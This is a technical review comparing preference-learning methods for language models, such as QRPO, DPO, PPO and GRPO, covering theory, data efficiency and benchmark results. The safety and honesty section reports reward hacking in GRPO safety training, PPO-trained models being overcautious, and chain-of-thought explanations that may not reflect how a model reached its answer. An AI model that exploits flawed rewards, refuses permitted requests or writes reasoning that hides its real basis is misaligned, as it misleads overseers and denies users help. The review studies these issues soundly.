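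Ranks work badly for hard problems with pass/fail scores. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, a wrong answer has a rank of 0.99, because it ties with all the other wrong answers, and a correct one has a rank of 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy for these ranks solves the problem only about 1.1% of the time. The best policy for the original scores of 0 and 1 would solve it 99.6% of the time. Matrenok and colleagues' experiments don't include this case, because they use scores that can be treated as continuous.

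### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, all trained offline. They trained 225 models with each algorithm, varying the base model, dataset, learning rate, β and source of the responses. The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored the chat responses for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for each method's best model, chosen on a validation set.

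| | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO led on Llama, beating SimPO by 1.4 points on Magpie-Air and 2.8 on UltraFeedback. On Mistral it had little or no advantage, and without the length correction it did worse than DPO, by 3.2 points on Magpie-Air and 2.3 on UltraFeedback.

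On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests passed, QRPO raised Llama's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%, while supervised fine-tuning on correct programs lowered it to 18.8%. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest, given error margins of 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. REBEL uses the size of score differences, which DPO discards, but did worse than DPO, so discarding this information may not fully explain DPO's weaker result. Knowing how a program compares with the reference model's usual output may be more useful than knowing the size of score differences.

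The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. When the reference model had written the training responses, adding more reference responses steadily improved the results. When a stronger model had written the training responses, one to three reference responses were enough, because most training responses scored higher than nearly all of the reference model's. The best chat models were trained with one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback.

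QRPO's protection against likelihood displacement depends on β, which sets the rank a response must exceed to become more likely. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.77, and chosen responses became more likely while rejected ones became less likely, as intended. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.95, and both kinds became less likely. The best chat results came from a much lower value, β = 0.0003. Runs with a low β improved quickly but later got sharply worse, and Matrenok and colleagues advise against low values for models that must handle many tasks. They recommend several rounds at a higher β, with new responses and an updated reference model each time.

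They also found that length correlated less with the implicit reward in QRPO and REBEL than in DPO and SimPO, and suggest that turning scores into pairs brings back a length bias that ArmoRM's training had reduced. But a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee short responses. For Llama trained on UltraFeedback, the length correction lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, the largest drop for any model in the comparison.

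The experiments didn't include PPO or GRPO, and Matrenok and colleagues leave the comparison with GRPO as an open question. By the earlier count of operations, QRPO with three reference responses needs about 22NT per prompt, including generating and scoring them, compared with 112NT for a GRPO group of eight. With 20 reference responses it needs about 90NT, not much less than GRPO, although the responses can still all be generated in parallel before training starts.

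## How much preference data each method needs

"Sample efficiency" can refer to the number of preference judgements or the number of generated responses, and a method can use few of one and many of the other. For example, a PPO run can use a reward model trained on 60,000 judgements and generate millions of responses. In the theory of preference learning, the term mostly refers to judgements.

### When a network cannot represent the answer

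Even with unlimited preference judgements and perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may produce different policies. Here RLHF means training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on whether the reward model can match the true reward for some setting of its weights, and whether the policy network can likewise match the best policy. The paper judges the resulting policies by their average true reward minus the KL penalty.

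| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good, even against online DPO | Either can win |

In an example from their proofs, the reference model gives equal probability to three responses, A, B and C. A and B have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The best policy splits its probability between A and B and almost never writes C.

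Now suppose the policy network can only give C a score halfway between its scores for A and B. Only the gap between those two scores is free to change, and in this example it is at most 4. The network can therefore make C rarer only by favouring A over B or B over A.

With RLHF, the reward model learns all three rewards correctly. The policy can then make B less likely without losing reward, because A is just as good. At the maximum gap, A has a probability of 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%. With DPO, the pairs in which A beats C raise A's score, and the pairs in which B beats C raise B's score equally. The judges also rate A and B as equals, so the loss is lowest when the probabilities don't change, and C stays at 33%. Fresh pairs don't help, because online DPO converges to the same solution.

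The reward model can also be limited in what it can represent, while the policy can represent anything. If the reward model must give C the average of A's and B's rewards, it fits the judgements best by giving all three the same reward. RLHF then leaves the policy the same as the reference model, while DPO reaches the best policy. The table gives the value of the objective in each case.

| Network with the limitation | RLHF | DPO |
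|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Policy | 9.93 | 8.00 |
| Reward model | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Both | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The two methods tie, as in the last row, whenever the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, because both then fit the same functions to the same judgements and end at the same policy. Online DPO can do better than either. If the rewards of A, B and C were 24, 12 and 0, offline DPO would give A a probability of 59%, because the pairs in which B beats C pull the policy towards B. Online DPO generates fewer of these pairs as B becomes rarer, which raises A's probability to 87%.

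If the reward model and the policy have different limitations, either method can perform better. A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which training a limited policy with such a reward model gives a worse result than DPO.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the weak policy but worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The RLHF runs used a regression on pairs of newly generated responses instead of PPO, so the experiments test the two-stage design but not PPO itself.

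### DPO as a misspecified estimator

Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (2026), Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee apply the term to DPO and, as Shi and colleagues describe it, characterise the problem geometrically. If we picture each reward function as a point in space, the ones that the policy's log-ratios can express form a surface. If the true reward lies off that surface, DPO can only return the point on it that best fits the judgements.

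DPO's result depends on which pairs the judges compared. In the example with the limited policy, DPO kept all three probabilities equal because each pair was equally common. If A and C were compared three times as often as either of the other pairs, DPO would give A 52%, B 18% and C 30%, even with the same preferences. Given enough judgements, a reward model that can represent the true rewards would recover them from either dataset.

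The choice of pairs is therefore one possible remedy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between DPO's gradient and that of the true objective. The true objective weights each pair by the error in its reward gap, whereas DPO weights it by the error in the predicted preference probability. Suppose the true gap is 8 and the policy's implicit gap is 4. The preference probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.982, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.018. For a true gap of 1 and an implicit gap of 0, the weight is 0.231. The first pair's error is four times as large, so it should get four times the weight, but DPO gives it about a thirteenth.

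PILAF corrects for this by sampling pairs with large implicit gaps more often. For each prompt, it draws either two responses from the current policy, or one from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model and one from a version moved closer to it. Relative to pairs with no gap, pairs with an implicit gap of 4 become about 14 times as common as they are under ordinary on-policy sampling. In the example, the two errors then get about the same push, which is closer to the right ratio but still not equal to it.

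The correction works well only when the policy's implicit gaps are already close to the true ones. In the GPT-2 tests, Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 or 4, and RLHF's advantage over online DPO became clear as the scale rose. They used ordinary on-policy sampling because they considered it very close to PILAF at β = 0.1.

Feng and colleagues report that PILAF cut annotation and computation costs by over 40% in iterative DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, so the experiment measures how many labels the method needs when the labels follow a consistent rule. The saving could be smaller with people, who contradict each other, or with a low β, which makes PILAF's pairs more like ordinary ones.

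Changing the loss is another option. Shi and colleagues suggest fitting reward gaps with a squared error on fresh samples, roughly as online versions of IPO do, but they say they don't have a practical replacement with a theoretical guarantee.

### Judging and generating

A reward model adds no information to the judgements it learns from, so any benefit from using one must have another source. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, that judging a response is simpler than generating one. If a simple reward explains the judgements, the reward model can learn it from fewer judgements. Policy gradient training then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a small fraction of those the network could represent.

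A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the best policy's probability for each next token has to reflect how well the reference model would do from there, averaged over every continuation. Suppose a mathematics solution can open in two ways that are equally likely under the reference model. The reference model then reaches the right answer 10% of the time after one opening and 1% after the other. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.1, the best policy makes the first opening about 10 times as likely as the second. DPO therefore has to learn from preferences how often the reference model succeeds after each opening, as well as the difference between right and wrong answers.

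Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to fall short of its target. This would explain why InstructGPT could pair a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They also cite Swamy and colleagues' experiments, in which policies needed larger networks than reward models did and online DPO added little for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

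One objection is that the usual reward model is the same network as the policy with a different output layer. If both can represent the same rewards, the argument from representation gives no reason to expect either method to do better, so any advantage must come from how easily each network learns from limited data. Another objection is that the reward may be hard to learn. A preference for a program that passes its tests has a short description, but a preference for good advice may not. In the GPT-2 experiments, a poor reward model was enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

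The argument also implies that online DPO should perform worse than policy gradient methods when the policy network is the limiting factor, because both use a judge but only policy gradient methods optimise the reward directly. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, online DPO and GRPO performed about equally. The policy network's limits may therefore matter less in larger models, though one model isn't enough to establish that.

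### Preferences that depend on few features

Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO can need far more judgements than reward learning even when both networks can represent the truth. In their construction, a network describes each token by d features, but the part of the reward to be learned depends on only k of them. They measure the average squared error in the reward gaps of the n pairs in the dataset. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are

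$$\text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{reward learning: at most } \frac{k \log d}{n}$$

With d = 10,000 and k = 20, the numerators are 10,000 and 184, so DPO would need about 54 times as many judgements for the same error.

The proof uses responses of two tokens. The second token's features contain a term that depends on all d features of the first token. The reward model gets this term as part of its input, so it only has to learn the k relevant weights for the first token. The term is the same for every possible second token, so the policy's softmax over those tokens cancels it. The policy must therefore build the term into its probabilities for the first token, which means learning d weights instead of k.

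Several assumptions carry the result:

- Both methods already know the correct weights for the second token, and in every response in the dataset the second token repeats the first.
- The reward learner has to find the best set of k features. With 10,000 features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10^61 possible sets, so it can't check them all.
- The proof that DPO can't do better needs at least about d² log d pairs, or 900 million in this example.

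Penalising large weights is a practical alternative to searching every set, with a guaranteed error of about √(k log d / n). In the example, this bound is smaller than d/n only below about 540,000 pairs. At 900 million pairs, where the lower bound for DPO begins to apply, it is about 40 times larger than d/n. The penalised method may do better than its guarantee, but the two bounds don't prove that it beats DPO.

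The factor of 54 also depends on an optimistic value of k. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its frozen features. With 10,000 features, those shares reduce the factor to between 1.4 and 2.6. If the policy is a single softmax over whole responses instead of a sequence of tokens, both methods need the same amount of data.

To check the prediction, they trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. When data was scarce, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on judgements of both general quality and safety. Neither run searched for a small set of features, so the result supports the ranking but not the formula. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they compared a reward model with a DPO policy trained on the same pairs.

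### Coverage

The number of judgements a method needs also depends on which responses the judges compare. Suppose the best policy includes a worked example in half of its responses, but the starting model does so once in a thousand. Among 10,000 pairs from the starting model, only about 20 contain one response with a worked example and one without, and those 20 judgements are the only evidence about worked examples in the data. Among 10,000 pairs from the best policy, about 5,000 would differ in this way.

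*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with a coefficient, C. For every combination of features, the variance under the best policy is divided by the variance under the policy that generated the data. C is the largest of these ratios, so a high C means poor coverage. For the worked examples alone, the variances are 0.25 and 0.001, so the ratio is 250.

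In the worst case, estimating the best policy's parameters to within ε provably takes at least about C/ε² judgements if all the pairs come from the starting model. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many judgements, and poor coverage multiplies the total by increasing C.

This bound applies to every method that learns only from those judgements, including training a reward model on them and then running PPO, however many rollouts PPO generates. When online training beats offline training on the same human labels, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, it must be making better use of the information in those labels.

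### How on-policy training improves its own coverage

If judges can compare new responses during training, the policy can improve the data it learns from. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version of on-policy DPO that keeps the original reference model, relies on an exact judge and fits each new policy only to the latest batch of pairs. Each batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch has better coverage.

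A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the policy's parameters start at a distance of 10 from the best ones, C is the exponential of the current distance, and a batch of n pairs reduces the distance to √(C/n). The table shows the results for three successive batches of 2,200 pairs each.

| Batch | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 3.16 |
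| 2 | 3.16 | 23.7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

If all 6,600 pairs came from the starting model, the distance would fall only to 1.8. Reaching the same final distance offline would take about 44 million pairs. But the first batch has to be large enough. With 200 pairs per batch, the estimated distance after the first batch would be 10.5, and the policy would make no progress.

In the full theory, on-policy DPO needs roughly R²/ε² or C log(R/ε) judgements in total, whichever is larger, where R limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one. The number of judgements needed for poor coverage is therefore no longer multiplied by the number needed for high precision. Kim and colleagues suggest using more samples early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

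These formulas describe how the requirements grow, but a team can't use them to work out how many pairs to buy. Even with favourable settings and only 10 features, the constants in the proof make the batch size more than 280,000 times C. The theory also assumes that the policy is a linear softmax model that can represent the best policy, and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It therefore leaves out the case where the network can't represent the best policy, in which Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can stay at the wrong policy forever. More judgements don't fix that problem, although they do fix poor coverage.

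Careful sampling can also reduce the number of rounds needed. Kim and colleagues design a distribution of prompts and responses that represents every combination of features well, and mix it equally with the policy's own responses. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of judgements no longer depends on C. However, computing the distribution means solving a separate problem for every prompt over all its possible responses, which isn't yet practical for language models.

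If a reward model supplies the judgements, the policy can learn more from each pair of responses by fitting the difference in their scores, as REBEL does, than by fitting a sampled preference label. In theory, the error from using only n responses then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the reward model's own error remains.

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Over five rounds of new pairs, the policy improved substantially. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the pairs from the first round, stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. The on-policy run also received five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more labels.

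## Direct comparisons of the two methods

In theory, either method could perform better, depending on the networks and the data, so choosing between them requires evidence from trained models. PPO outperformed DPO in two broad studies from 2024. Later results depend on the task, the size of the model and sometimes the rule used to parse its answers, and few of these studies compare the methods on equal terms.

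### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both methods have the same:

- starting model, including any extra supervised fine-tuning
- feedback, so that PPO's reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO
- tuning effort, because poor settings can ruin a run, as Xu and colleagues found with basic PPO
- amount of computation, or at least a record of how much each one used
- number of random seeds, ideally three or more, to show how much the results vary between otherwise identical runs

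A comparison can rarely match both feedback and computation, because an online method generates extra responses even when it learns from the same labels. A study can still be informative if it matches the feedback and reports how much computation each method used.

The test also has to be large enough. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has 1,319 test questions. If a model answers half of them correctly, its score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 200 questions, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

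### Programming and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models of three sizes on APPS, the programming benchmark from their PPO experiments. PPO took its reward directly from the test results. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem and the tests determined which were correct. If none was correct, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

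| Model size | Problems | Supervised fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 13B | Competition | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

PPO helped more as the model grew. At 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, but at 34 billion it more than doubled the score on competition problems. Iterative DPO scored below the supervised model at every size.

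CodeContests is harder. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, these are filtered to 10 using the public tests, and the problem counts as solved if any of the 10 passes the hidden tests. On this measure, known as 10@1k, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of problems after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO.

A score of zero means that the DPO run collapsed. After one epoch, the model was writing many meaningless code fragments. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, because the pairs came from the dataset instead of the model, and correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can be very similar. The result is strong evidence against this recipe but weaker evidence against DPO for code in general, since offline DPO clearly improved the pass rate in Matrenok and colleagues' LeetCode experiments.

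The gaps were smaller in dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons, and scored the results with a reward model they hadn't used in training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so the new responses and reward model in iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. PPO won 36% of comparisons against iterative DPO and lost 28%.

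Their safety experiments used SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. For Llama 2 7B, iterative DPO gave safe responses 99.9% of the time and PPO 99.5%. PPO was much more helpful, with a score of +1.69 compared with −2.96 for iterative DPO. (Zero is the score of Beaver, a model released with the dataset.)

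Plain DPO was safe 95.8% of the time and scored −2.86 for helpfulness, but the training data made that helpfulness score hard to improve. These figures match a run for which Xu and colleagues had removed every pair of safe responses, the only pairs ranked by helpfulness. When they kept those pairs and removed only the pairs of unsafe responses, DPO scored +2.46 but was safe only 80.8% of the time. PPO, starting from the same model, still did better on both measures, scoring +4.47 and being safe 99.6% of the time.

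### The same labels on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues controlled the feedback more carefully by training PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and taking PPO's prompts from the same dataset. Both methods started from TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and learned from at most 60,908 pairs. They evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Each cell in the table gives DPO's score first, then PPO's.

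| Training data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
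| UltraFeedback | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
| Average lead of PPO | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant. But the results for individual categories varied a lot between datasets. More than half of PPO's lead in coding comes from DPO making the model worse at coding than it was before training, especially on Nectar. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between two models' answers. Training on those votes made both models less safe, especially the DPO model. On the other four datasets, PPO was an average of 0.2 points behind in safety. PPO's deficit in truthfulness comes largely from Nectar, and it was ahead on UltraFeedback.

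PPO also gained 1.3 points in reasoning. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions, which may explain the gain.

The data mattered more than the algorithm. Average scores for DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 training datasets, whereas switching to PPO never added more than 1.2 points. Within UltraFeedback, the strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference, so the judgements and the variety of prompts were probably what mattered.

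PPO can also train on unlabelled prompts, an advantage that comparisons on equal data leave out. PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and GSM8K's training questions as prompts. A broader mix with extra mathematics and coding prompts didn't improve overall performance, and it lowered a Llama 3 8B model's average score from 65.8 to 58.9.

The comparison by Ivison and colleagues shows which method performed better when both used the same labels. They didn't measure computation, so we can't tell from their results which method would perform better with the same amount of it.

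### One framework for many algorithms

Li (2026) compared more algorithms in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* and ran some of them with several seeds. The preprint introduces OxRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same code for loading models, preparing data and evaluating results. The experiments consist of about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. In all but the last column, answers had to be in a fixed format.

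| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
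| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 points. Its three training runs, each with a different seed, scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But SGRPO used 2.8 GPU-hours and DPO used 0.33. The two methods also received different feedback. A program checked each new answer during SGRPO training, while DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs the model had written. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO did slightly worse than DPO and used far more GPU time, perhaps because the smaller model found too few correct solutions to learn from.

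Of the other two online methods, GSPO barely improved on the untrained model at 0.5 billion parameters, and the model of that size trained with CISPO answered almost nothing correctly. In the CISPO runs, the trainer clipped 73–85% of the ratios and the KL divergence became undefined, which suggests a bug or unsuitable settings. GSPO had improved two of the three models in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Li's result therefore favours only one online method, on one benchmark.

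The differences almost disappeared on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, including those trained with DPO and SGRPO, scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the models. Li reasonably concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But these models were trained on GSM8K, so the result doesn't show that the methods would perform equally after training on MATH. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 after training on a broader set of mathematics problems.

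### When the format decides the ranking

The results for larger models depend on how the evaluation program finds the answer. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the program required the set format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the model's score under the strict rule but lowered it under the flexible rule, to 44.3% and 42.9% respectively.

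At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest of the offline methods under the strict rule, after scoring lowest at every smaller size. Li presents this reversal as a main finding and attributes it to model size. Under the flexible rule, however, DPO came first and SimPO fourth of five. SimPO seems to have taught the model to format its answers well, which is useful if another program has to read them but doesn't mean the model solves more problems.

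There are other reasons for caution about the 7-billion-parameter results. A software fault made the supervised and offline runs ignore the random seed, so repeated runs gave identical results. Li fixed the fault and retrained the smaller models but not the largest ones. No online method was run at this size, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO's lead over DPO grows, shrinks or reverses in larger models. The work is also a single-author preprint.

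### Testing the variants of DPO

Li also trained plain DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 comparisons would produce about one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19 (the standard Bonferroni correction). No alternative significantly beat plain DPO, which scored 49.8%. ORPO came closest to doing so, at 53.9%. SimPO was significantly worse than plain DPO, at 38.2%.

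The test rules out very large gains, but it could easily miss useful ones. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between seeds. With five seeds per method and such a strict threshold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 7 points. Li's estimate of 1 point is far too optimistic. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may be real.

The preprint also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value on all five seeds, yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20. The evaluation always picked the most likely token, so identical training should have given identical accuracy. The preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy.

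SimPO's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. With Li's β of 0.1 and margin of 0.5, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to be 5 higher than the rejected one's to meet the margin. Tokens in the chosen response would then have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as those in the rejected one. Almost no pair could meet that requirement, so training would keep raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's in every pair.

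Li estimates that model size makes a difference of about 50 points, online training 9 and the choice of loss 1. Most of the size effect existed before training, since the untrained models already scored from 10.7% to 75.8%. The estimate for the loss looks too low, because IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points in the main comparison and SimPO fell more than 10 points behind.

### Strict output formats

A malformed answer can be worse than a mediocre one if a machine has to act on it. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models to adjust a loudspeaker. The model reads a request such as "make it warmer" and must reply with two numbers between −6 and 6 in square brackets.

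The researchers used about 90,000 listener judgements to estimate how likely people were to approve of each setting. This gave them a map of scores for each request, so they didn't need a reward model. GRPO used the map as its reward, with a reward of −1 for malformed replies. DPO trained on preference pairs built from the same map. They tried four values of β and tested the models on requests about vocal clarity, which they had left out of training. The table shows the percentage of replies in the correct format.

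| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 69 |
| 1.0 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

Training with GRPO kept outputs in the required format at almost every setting because breaking the format rules always reduced the reward. DPO could train the model to avoid only the mistakes in its dataset, and lowering the probability of those mistakes could make new ones more likely.

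The row for β = 0 doesn't support this explanation, however. At that value, the DPO loss in the paper equals log 2 for every pair, whatever the policy does, so its gradient is zero and training should leave the model unchanged. The 0% may instead show how the untrained model responds to the short prompt, or the training code may differ from the formula. The larger model's 10% at β = 1 is also hard to explain as drift, because a higher β should keep the policy closer to its starting point.

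Format errors account for much of the difference in quality between GRPO and DPO. The larger model's best average score was 0.53 with GRPO and 0.32 with DPO, where 1 is the best setting for a request and a malformed reply counts as 0. DPO's average rises to about 0.46 if we count only its valid replies. A sampler that permits only valid coordinates could prevent these errors under either method, but Stylianou and colleagues left it out to expose the difference. Training took about six hours per model with GRPO and about one with DPO.

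The best result came from using GRPO first and then DPO. The DPO stage used the GRPO model's own good and bad replies, plus the best settings from the map when the model hadn't found them. This raised the larger model's score from 0.52 to 0.60 when GRPO had used 16 rollouts per prompt, and four more seeds averaged 0.58. But adding DPO made the model worse with 2, 8 or 32 rollouts, so the combination needs careful tuning.

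### Safety and honesty

The evidence on safety is mixed. Xu and colleagues found PPO and iterative DPO about equally safe, and Ivison and colleagues found a clear gap on only one dataset. However, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that methods using only fresh rollouts did poorly on safety training of Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO did worst. The paper attributes these results to reward hacking, which was reduced by using a hybrid loss to train on stored examples of compliance and refusal as well. Fresh samples give the policy more chances to exploit a flawed reward, and no program can check whether a response is safe the way it can check a sum.

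Consistency between runs matters for safety too. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a preference and another away from it, then took the difference between their weights. For helpfulness, this difference was almost the same across three seeds with DPO (average cosine similarity 0.999) but varied greatly with PPO (0.257). Very different weights can produce similar behaviour, so the low similarity doesn't prove that the PPO models behaved inconsistently. The PPO models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the DPO models, but tended to be overcautious.

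To assess a model's honesty, it helps to know whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,200 GSM8K examples per method. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO and DPO were almost equally accurate (75.5% and 74.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200), but GRPO scored clearly higher on two measures of faithfulness. The first measure is whether the model's reasoning implies a reference explanation (0.491 against 0.314), and the second is a larger model's rating of the reasoning for coherence and correctness (0.748 against 0.576).

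Both measures assess the quality of the explanation, but a model can write a correct, coherent solution that has little to do with how it reached the answer. A more direct test of whether the explanation reflects the model's reasoning would put a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether, when the model follows the hint, its explanation discloses this.

Something also seems to have gone wrong in training the smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.5% with GRPO and 16.5% with DPO, both lower than at 1.5 billion. At 7 billion, it was 72.0% with GRPO and 43.5% with DPO. In Li's experiments, the same model scored 75.8% before training. Li's tests used different prompts and numerical precision, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but DPO probably made this model worse. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same settings at every size and suspect that those settings caused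 the collapse. GRPO training also directly rewarded using the right format, while DPO training did not.

### Reward quality and larger models

Differences in reward quality may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that online methods significantly outperform offline ones when a strong reward model or a program that checks outputs is available, and that the quality of a learned reward model is critical. This fits PPO's large gains on code, where tests supplied the reward, and its smaller gains in dialogue.

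Tuning is another source of disagreement. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports that, on a Llama model for statistics, GRPO was very sensitive to its settings and the data mix, and often improved one ability at the expense of another. DPO gave better results overall, but two of the three DPO models started from versions of the model that GRPO never used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

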